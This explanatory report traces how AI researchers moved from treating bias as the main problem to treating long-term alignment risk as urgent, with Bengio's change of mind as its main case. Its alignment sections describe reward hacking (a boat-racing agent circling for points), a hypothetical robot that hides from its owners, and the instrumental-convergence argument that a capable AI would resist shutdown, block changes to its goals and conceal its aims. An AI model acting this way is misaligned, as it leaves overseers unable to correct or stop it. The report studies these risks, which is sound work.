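# The Shift Among AI Researchers from Bias to Long-Term Alignment Risk

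## What are present harms and alignment risk, and who works on each?

Some researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence work on *present harms*, the damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, misinformation and the exploitation of workers. Others work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. A failure of alignment could lead to *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. At worst, it could lead to human extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which the field calls *existential risk*. Researchers customarily call both loss of control and existential risk from advanced AI *long-term risk*.

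Around 2023, several of the best-known people in AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to treat alignment as an urgent problem rather than one for the distant future. They had built AI systems for a living and had seen discrimination as one of the technology's main social problems, but few of them had specialised in studying bias. Many researchers who did specialise in it objected to the new emphasis. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports over 30,000 signatories and describes the response of researchers who thought the letter dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing.

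### Bias: an audit of face analysis

*Algorithmic bias* is systematic error or unfair treatment by an automated system that affects some groups more than others. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) measured it in three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that labeled photographs of faces "male" or "female".

The existing test sets were of little use for the purpose. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled where each face belonged on a six-point scale of skin type, and the researchers split the scale in the middle into "lighter" and "darker". Official portraits are easy material for a computer,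 since the sitter faces the camera in decent light. These were the shares of faces that each product labelled wrongly:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The bottom row is the one a vendor would be tempted to advertise, and it hides the rest. An overall error rate is just the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the test. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the parliamentarians, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%. For Microsoft that gives:

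(0.213 × 20.8) + (0.250 × 6.0) + (0.233 × 1.7) + (0.303 × 0.0) ≈ 6.3

Now apply the same four error rates to the mix of people in IJB-A, and the total drops to about 2.2%. The product is exactly as bad as before for darker-skinned women; the test simply contains fewer of them. (The real figure would differ, because IJB-A uses messier photographs, but the effect of the mix would remain.)

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether picture quality explained the gap in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the parliament included people of many skin types. Microsoft's product labelled every man and every lighter-skinned woman there correctly, but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. The cause is less certain, because the vendors did not say what data they had trained on.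 Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were scarce in that data.

The companies responded quickly to the publicity. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of those faces, respectively.

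Gender Shades tested how well software guesses sex, but most of the worry about face recognition concerns identification. An identification system can fail to match two photographs of one person (a false negative) or wrongly match photographs of two different people (a false positive), as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains. A false positive in a police search can lead officers to suspect an innocent person. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software British police use to search a national database of custody photographs. The laboratory searched for people who had no photograph in its test database and counted how often the software returned a match anyway. At one match threshold, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white subjects, 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

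A stricter threshold removed the false matches but made the software miss about 8% of the people who were in the database, so making it fairer meant losing some leads. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that police forces had complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and that they won the right to keep using the biased one. The British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test says that trained staff check every possible match, that police treat matches as intelligence and not as evidence, and that the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm.

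Human checks help only if people carry them out. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who treated the software's candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest. Developers also have technical work left to do. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps between groups remained in the US standards agency's September 2026 results. Eight years after Gender Shades, bias in face analysis is partly an engineering fault that companies can reduce when someone exposes it, and partly a result of what institutions will tolerate.

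### Alignment: a boat race

The alignment example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that OpenAI trained an AI agent to play in 2016. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, a method in which the agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress towards the finish, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it circled, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

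The system had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) describes the error in terms of the *optimal policy*, the behaviour that earns the most reward. The designers awarded points for hitting targets, which made circling optimal even though it wasn't what they wanted.

Developers of today's language models face the same difficulty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that they cannot train directly on what they want, so they train on a stand-in, or *proxy*, built from human ratings, labels by other AI systems or automatic checks. The paper defines an output's "proxy gap" as its true reward minus its proxy reward. *Reward hacking* occurs when training pushes a model towards outputs that score well on the proxy but do worse by the true standard.

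Economists call the general principle Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more exact pattern, which it found with high probability across a wide range of simulated environments. Raising the proxy measure improves the true result at first, because the two rise together over the range of ordinary behaviour. Past some point, raising the proxy further makes the true result worse. Tests can miss a bad proxy because it looks fine in the early stage.

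*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested what happens as systems get better at their tasks by giving agents faulty proxy rewards and varying their ability in several ways. Larger models earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Longer training helped for a while and then hurt. Agents that could act more precisely kept about the same proxy reward while their true reward fell, and agents with better information earned slightly less true reward. Sometimes the true reward dropped abruptly, so tests on a weaker system might have given no warning. The experiments used simulated tasks and one of the effects was small, but the direction is what one would expect, because a more capable agent is better at finding where the proxy and the intention differ.

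That makes the mistake larger, but not necessarily harder to correct. OpenAI's boat was easy to correct because people could watch it and change the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical office robot whose reward depends on finding no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision. It might also hide from people so that they cannot tell it about new messes, which would block the information its owners need to fix the problem. Autonomy also makes mistakes harder to correct. A person can reject a program's recommendation, but a program that runs an industrial process can do damage before anyone can step in.

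The most serious version of the worry concerns systems that could plan around their owners. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, sets out the standard argument, which he credits to Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has two premises:

- The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not have humane goals.
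- The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. A system that no longer runs cannot achieve its goal, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to resist shutdown. It has a similar reason to keep people from changing the goal, to acquire resources, and to hide what it is after until it is strong enough to win.

If both premises hold, a capable system would try to prevent the usual remedy for a mis-stated goal, which is to notice the mistake, stop the system and fix the goal. The argument is theoretical and applies to systems that pursue a goal over time and understand their own situation. The boat agent did neither in any relevant sense. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, grants that the framework lacks the certainty of a mathematical theorem, though he thinks it has withstood more than a decade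 of criticism.

In both cases, a convenient number stood in for what people cared about, but the remedies differ. A police force can switch off a biased face search tomorrow, and the difficulty is persuading it to do so. The fear with a sufficiently capable misaligned system is that nobody could switch it off, even if everyone wanted to.

### How two communities formed

*AI safety*, the research community centred on alignment, robustness and catastrophic risk from capable systems, began among philosophers and writers outside mainstream AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both asked what would happen if someone built a machine much more intelligent than people. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard treatment of the question. Häggström still recommends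 it to newcomers but warns that it predates the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which current AI is based. Bristow and colleagues find older roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory. The community also drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with the means available. Many effective altruists hold that people in the far future matter as much as people now, a view known as longtermism.

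*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these concerns into something that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Its authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Reward hacking was one of five problems, and the office robot illustrated the other four as well:

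- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must learn to bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, though nobody has time to judge every item for it.
- **Safe exploration:** it should experiment with mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

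Amodei and colleagues avoided Bostrom's scenarios, writing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to speculation without precision. They also expressed strong support for work on fairness and privacy. Their fifth problem fits Gender Shades well, if Buolamwini and Gebru were right that the products had been trained on too few faces of the kind they failed on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the five problems each with a real system in use, to find what the original scheme had left out. In 2016, most AI researchers still believed that alignment in Bostrom's sense could wait.

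*AI ethics*, the research community focused on fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed systems, has different origins. Roytburg and Miller trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies, the field that examines how societies shape their technologies. Computer scientists also contributed by measuring bias directly. Buolamwini and Gebru cite, for example, a 2016 study of Word2Vec, a widely used method of representing words as numbers. When the researchers used it to complete the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to", it produced "homemaker".

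Two conferences for the field began in 2018. The Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (now FAccT) first met on 23 and 24 February, and its proceedings include the audit by Buolamwini and Gebru. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) published Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up in 2019 and a short version of the argument by Bristow and colleagues in 2024.

Because of their different origins, the two communities explain failures differently. Roytburg and Miller, who also found that the two seldom write papers together, say roughly that a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the society and institutions that produced the system and ask whose interests the objective served. The British police searches show why the ethics researcher's approach is useful, since no change to the reward or the training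 data would have settled how many innocent people a force may flag to get more leads.

### Disputed names

In a November 2022 talk, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI to work on safety, said he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing. In Häggström's retelling, he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". This was a joking exaggeration, but even the names cause friction, and Bristow and colleagues discuss each in turn.

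They argue that "near-term" is inaccurate because bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. The term can also belittle people who work on these problems by suggesting that they are short-sighted. "Long-term" flatters those who adopt it, and it is probably wrong too, because systems that depart from their designers' intentions may do serious harm within a decade or may already be doing it. Häggström would drop "long-term". As late as 2020, the most careful forecast put the median date for transformative AI about thirty years away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years. He writes that calling something long-term when leading experts think it may happen this decade "invites confusion".

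The names "ethics" and "safety" are also poor labels for the two sides. Longtermism and effective altruism are positions in moral philosophy, so "ethics" doesn't describe only one side. Using "safety" only for human extinction implies that a discriminatory policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Calling a biased hiring system "misaligned" is a euphemism, and the term "alignment" leaves out the question of whose wishes a system should follow when people disagree. "Existential" has two uses, since some writers in AI ethics apply it to threats to the existence of particular people or communities.

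Bristow and colleagues object more broadly to the idea of two camps, which they call a "false binary". Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither the stereotype of someone who cares only about social harms and dismisses recent progress as hype, nor that of someone who cares only about extinction and sees only technical problems. People disagree about whether companies gain from talk of extinction, whether powerful models should be open to all, and how much control anyone has over the course of the technology. Both communities also want firmer regulation and doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously.

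The main remaining difference, on their account, is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Most of the alignment community expects continued progress to eventually make this possible, while most of the ethics community thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two communities also have different values. Alignment research leans towards the greatest good for the greatest number, including future generations, while ethics research prioritizes people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

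Bristow and colleagues rely largely on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they withhold some references to protect individuals. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how people argue than of how many hold each view. It is also compatible with Roytburg and Miller's finding, since researchers can share many opinions and still rarely work together.

This report uses the customary names for lack of better ones, without the implications that people object to. "AI ethics" and "AI safety" refer to the two research communities, and a person may belong to both or neither. "Long-term risk" means loss of control and existential risk from advanced AI, even when the speaker expects them within a few years. How soon someone expects them depends largely on their *timeline*, an estimate of when human-level or more capable AI will arrive. *Human-level AI* means AI that can do roughly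 all the intellectual work people can, though definitions vary between surveys.

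## Why did most AI researchers think alignment could wait?

From about 2014 to 2022, the usual public position among AI researchers was that alignment could wait. Many had not formed a position. David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning in Montreal, was already worried about human extinction when he joined the University of Montreal's deep learning group in 2013, and he wanted to know why the experts were not. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that he expected to find that they had good reasons, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. Mostly they hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

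Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and the press took up its argument. Krueger thinks his colleagues engaged with the subject only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, played down the concerns on Radio Canada and posted the interview to the group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the thread got 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. From the conversations around that time, Krueger best remembers Bengio pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. He says virtually everyone he talked to mocked him or accused him of fear-mongering.

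That is one man's account, and he was involved in the dispute. But Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a "taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. If he is right, more researchers had private doubts than the public statements of the period suggest. Still, those statements include better arguments than the one about whales.

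### Overpopulation on Mars

The most famous of them came from Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford, built it at Google and then moved to the Chinese search company Baidu. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. If someone asked how he could fail to care that people might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, he would answer that "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI might arrive in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know.

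Ng claimed both that the danger was remote and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Most of the argument that followed was about how remote the danger was.

Researchers who expected general AI in decades rather than centuries could still think alignment could wait. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, with individual estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away. It also noted that AI researchers had a record of overoptimistic predictions. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

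Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to settle the matter with a poll. In March 2016 the field's main scholarly association, AAAI, asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "we" would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied:

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of replies |
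|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), pointed out that he hadn't asked the experts whether they saw one. A person could expect advanced AI to arrive late and still worry about it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that expert forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Bostrom had also surveyed the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad for humanity on balance, or catastrophic.

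Russell's main reply to Ng was about lead time. As Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), put it, the right time to worry depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. The reasoning comes down to a subtraction:

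latest safe start = arrival date − time needed for a solution

If alignment takes 40 years (a figure used only for illustration), work must begin by 2020 to be ready for human-level AI in 2060, and by 2000 to be ready for it in 2040. Nobody knew how long alignment would take or when human-level AI would arrive, which is a reason to start early, since starting too late is the worse mistake. This argument was made before 2019. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still called for research, on the grounds that safety would need several decades of it.

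Russell also objected that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars "with no consideration for what ...".

All this shows that distance alone was not a good reason to wait, but it does not answer Ng's other claim. Engineers who learn of an asteroid know roughly what they are dealing with and can start work, but in 2015 it was much less clear what an alignment researcher should do first.

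### Weak systems and unknown designs

The systems of the time gave little cause for alarm. Etzioni's institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. He told the technology news site Inverse that 8,000 teams had entered and none had scored above 60% on the multiple-choice part. He told GeekWire that AI had only ever done very narrow tasks, and that self-driving cars were not going to band together and take over the White House. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), a report for Stanford's AI100 project, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind".

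Ng said that translation software had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that people learn in some very different way and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

This was a fair description of AI in 2015, but as a reason to wait, it assumed that AI would improve gradually enough for people to notice. Etzioni later made that assumption explicit. According to *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he proposed in 2020 watching for warning signs such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors and programs that could formulate their own learning problems. In his view, a machine passing the full Turing test, in which judges can't tell its conversation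 from a person's, would come too late to serve as a warning.

Russell wrote in 2016 that there were probably decades in which to plan, but he doubted that researchers could see a breakthrough coming. He liked to tell the story of Ernest Rutherford, who on September 11, 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction the next day. But this is one case, chosen because the breakthrough came so quickly, and Simon made the opposite error in his chess prediction by expecting progress too soon.

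To a researcher, probably the most respectable reason for delay was that it is hard to design safety mechanisms for a system when nobody knows what it will be. Bengio explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he and others reasoned this way because human-level AI seemed so far off that they imagined it would be quite unlike current methods.

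Russell answered that the problem lay in what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. People can't specify what they want completely and correctly, so the problem will arise whether the machine is a neural network or something nobody has thought of. Russell proposed building machines that are uncertain about the true objective and therefore defer more to people, and work on that could start at once.

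Later experience supports half of this. Reward hacking, which OpenAI's boat agent displayed in 2016, appeared again in large language models built later. But even when a problem recurs, remedies that worked on one kind of system may not work on the next, and Ng could reasonably have said that he was waiting for remedies that would.

### Harm to a young field

Deep learning was still a fringe subject in 2012, and by Krueger's account virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation about it. Etzioni complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" overlooked how AI could help prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg said that people who argued against AI were arguing against safer cars. In Washington, *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* (Atkinson, 2016) urged policymakers to avoid "retarding the progress" of the technology. Barbara Grosz,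 who chaired the AI100 standing committee, was milder, saying that openness about the technology's difficulties would "avert unjustified fear and suspicion" (Innovation Toronto, *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*).

Russell attributed much of this to tribalism. He was struck that the AI100 report had called superhuman robots probably not even possible without giving an argument, and he found it odd to defend AI by predicting that it would never succeed. He also thought ignoring the risks would hurt the field more than discussing them. Nuclear engineers who study meltdowns aren't against electricity, he argued, and accidents were what hurt nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

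The comparison shows that a disaster can do an industry great harm, but not that false alarms are harmless. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng wrote that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom". If the danger really was a phantom, his concern was reasonable.

### The problems that seemed more urgent

Ng told an audience at Stanford in 2017 that the hype about evil AI was whitewashing the much more serious issue of job displacement, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

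The most careful statement of priorities came from Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. Dietterich and Horvitz, in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), said computer scientists should keep investigating loss of control even if they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". "More importantly", they wanted intensive work on five nearer risks:

- programming errors in AI software
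- cyberattacks
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for a system that follows a badly worded instruction literally
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot
- the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Their example of the Sorcerer's Apprentice is a self-driving car that sets off at 125 miles an hour after someone tells it to reach the airport as quickly as possible. This is a small-scale alignment problem, and they noted that many stories of out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. So part of what they wanted done first was alignment work on a smaller scale.

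Discrimination is not on their list, and Ng named jobs instead. At least in 2015, prominent AI researchers did not yet use bias as their standard example of a problem more pressing than extinction. The 2016 White House report did raise justice, fairness and accountability. Bengio recalls thinking before 2023 that AI would turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

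There was a separate campaign against AI weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes an open letter in which 116 technology figures asked the United Nations for a ban, and it quotes Ng's remark about Mars as a less worried view. The two hardly conflict, because the letter was about machines that people would send to kill, while Ng was talking about machines that turn evil by themselves. Concern about weapons also did not rule out concern about alignment, since Russell campaigned on both issues.

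The White House argued for putting present problems first, because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost identical whether or not the long-term fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the security, privacy and safety risks already visible. That argument is persuasive if there are decades to learn from small problems, but with only a few years, a government might want to take steps that present risks alone would never justify, such as halting a training run.

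### Which arguments depended on the date

| Argument for waiting | If human-level AI turned out to be near |
|---|---|
| It is decades or centuries away | Falls |
| Existing systems are too incompetent to threaten anyone | Falls as the systems improve |
| Nobody can design safety methods for an unknown architecture | Mostly falls, since AI that arrives soon will probably resemble systems that researchers can already test |
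| Talk of danger harms the field | Survives, but a real accident becomes the bigger threat to the field |
| Bias, weapons and jobs are the real issues | Those problems are as real as before, but they are no longer a reason to postpone alignment |

Three of the five arguments for delay were connected. The incompetence of existing systems was a main reason to think human-level AI was distant, and Bengio expected its design to be unfamiliar because it was distant. A researcher who came to believe human-level AI was near would lose all three arguments at once.

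Other objections did not depend on when superintelligence would arrive. A quarter of Etzioni's respondents thought it never would. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, thought machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied that instrumental convergence would give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown anyway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that it would understand them but did not accept that it would care about them if its objective left them out. Shorter timelines need not have made researchers who agreed with LeCun or Brooks more worried.

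### Opinion in mid-2022

By then the field was less dismissive than its best-known quotations suggest. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. They counted only the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified. Respondents were asked to lean one way or the other on each statement, and the percentages exclude those who declined. Michael and colleagues deliberately left artificial general intelligence (AGI) undefined, so respondents used their own definitions.

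| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |
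| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important NLP problem | 17% |

The sample wasn't representative of the field. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. Michael and colleagues also didn't ask about alignment or dates, so their figures can't show how many people thought alignment could wait. But the figures make it hard to believe that most of the field shared Ng's view in 2022. Some respondents who rejected the statement about catastrophe commented that they would have accepted it if it had described something less severe than nuclear war.

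Women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall to find such a catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest that past harm to these groups may have left them pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology. Present harms may therefore have led these respondents to take the larger danger seriously.

Respondents who thought AGI should be a priority were also more likely to see recent models as steps toward it (74%, compared with 37% of those who didn't). On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would say existing techniques needed only more data and computing power to solve every important language problem, but 17% did. Solving those problems is not the same as reaching human-level AI, but most of these researchers expected that existing methods were missing something important.

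## What changed Yoshua Bengio's mind?

Yoshua Bengio also thought existing methods were missing something, and he had spent years trying to supply it. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, an AI research institute in the city. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. His change of mind is unusually well documented because he wrote about it within months, and Krueger, his former student, has published a less flattering recollection of the years before it.

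### Bias first

Bengio recalls that for most of his career, which began in 1986, he did not think about misuse because his results seemed far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He began to consider it when companies adopted deep learning. He worked on biases that could lead to discrimination, alongside drug discovery and climate change, and began talking with social scientists about ethical and legal limits. Those talks led to the Montreal Declaration of 2017–2018, a statement of principles for responsible AI. Mila's *AI for humanity* lists the declaration's ten values, including equity, privacy, democratic participation and prudence. In 2017 he also called for the breakup of Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, according to The Logic's *A father of AI looks on from Montreal, sick with worry*. Discrimination was one of his several concerns, but never his specialty.

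Bengio read the case for alignment in a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book. He accepted that existential risk deserved attention, but he didn't change what he worked on. He explains that he understood the danger intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him or his career.

Bengio thought it was good that some people studied AI safety, and he left the work to them. His long timelines only partly explain this. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he gives his old estimate for superhuman AI as 20 to 100 years. Russell's point about lead time already applied at 20 years, since nobody could promise a solution by then.

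Recollections of this period don't quite agree. In a 2024 University Affairs profile, *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’*, Bengio says that "only a few nuts like me" were urging care about malicious uses of AI. But Krueger remembers him attributing the alarm around 2014 to people who "read too much science fiction", and Bengio wrote in a 2023 essay that he was wrong and short-sighted to ignore misuse for so long. His account in the essay is more believable than the one in the profile because it is less flattering to him and he wrote it closer to the events. He may have been thinking of autonomous weapons when he spoke to the magazine.

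### ChatGPT and a new estimate

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures. He found questions that it answered incoherently, and took this as a sign that it was still far from "system 2" reasoning, the slow, deliberate kind that psychologists distinguish from quick intuition. Within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. The best systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected, and in most cases they could at least appear to reason. He thought they were essentially passing the Turing test "at some statistical threshold". This was close to the warning sign that Etzioni had thought would come too late.

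GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was visibly better at deliberate, or system 2, reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computing power, longer training or better data. He and others had published arguments that system 2 reasoning needed some missing ingredient. If those changes alone could supply part of it, the arguments were weaker than they had seemed.

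His own research also influenced him. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks that might close the rest of the gap. He was therefore combining what scaling had just achieved with what he hoped his research would add, and outsiders could check only the results of scaling.

He published the new estimate twice, in slightly different forms:

| Where | What he was predicting | Before | After |
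|---|---|---|---|
| Personal essay | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| FAQ | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |

It is odd to be more confident about the harder achievement. The two estimates are compatible if he saw some chance of human-level AI in under five years, but he was probably stating the same rough judgment twice. Counted from 2023, the range runs from 2028 to 2043, so nobody can check it yet. In July 2026 he told UN News (2026) that AI was approaching or surpassing human capabilities in many domains.

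In the FAQ, Bengio answers objections from an imagined sceptic. One good objection is that researchers often think they are nearing the top of the mountain, only to find a higher one behind it. Bengio replies "Very true", but says his concern doesn't depend on scaling being enough. Companies were putting billions of dollars into the remaining problems, and some of that work might succeed within a few years.

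This is a good reason to take a five-year timeline seriously, but a much weaker reason to be 90% or 95% sure that the answer lies within twenty years. Someone who has just discovered that his forecasts were badly wrong would normally widen his range, but Bengio's narrowed from 80 years to 15. The upper end of his new range is therefore doubtful, though his case for acting depends mostly on the lower end.

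### From a date to a decision

An early date matters more if AI won't stop at the human level. Bengio took that part of his reasoning from a talk by Hinton about the advantages of digital hardware. By Bengio's figure, speech carries about 39 bits of information per second, while computers can copy everything a network has learned directly to another. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and each takes up 16 bits:

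- by speech: 16 trillion bits ÷ 39 bits per second ≈ 13,000 years
- over a link that carries 100 billion bits per second: 160 seconds

The comparison overstates the machine's advantage. A short sentence can tell a listener a lot because the listener already knows so much, and copying a trillion parameters doesn't transfer a trillion facts. Direct copying also requires networks of the same design, and it doesn't speed up learning that has to wait for a laboratory experiment. But a company with one human-level system could soon run thousands of copies that share what they learn directly, which no group of people can do.

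Bengio also worried that someone could turn a harmless chatbot to malicious ends with almost no effort, using a prompt or a small amount of extra training. AutoGPT, a program released in spring 2023, put a language model in a loop so that it could set itself tasks and carry them out on the internet. Someone then made ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. Bengio took this as a joke because the model was nowhere near competent enough, but he asked what would happen in five or ten years.

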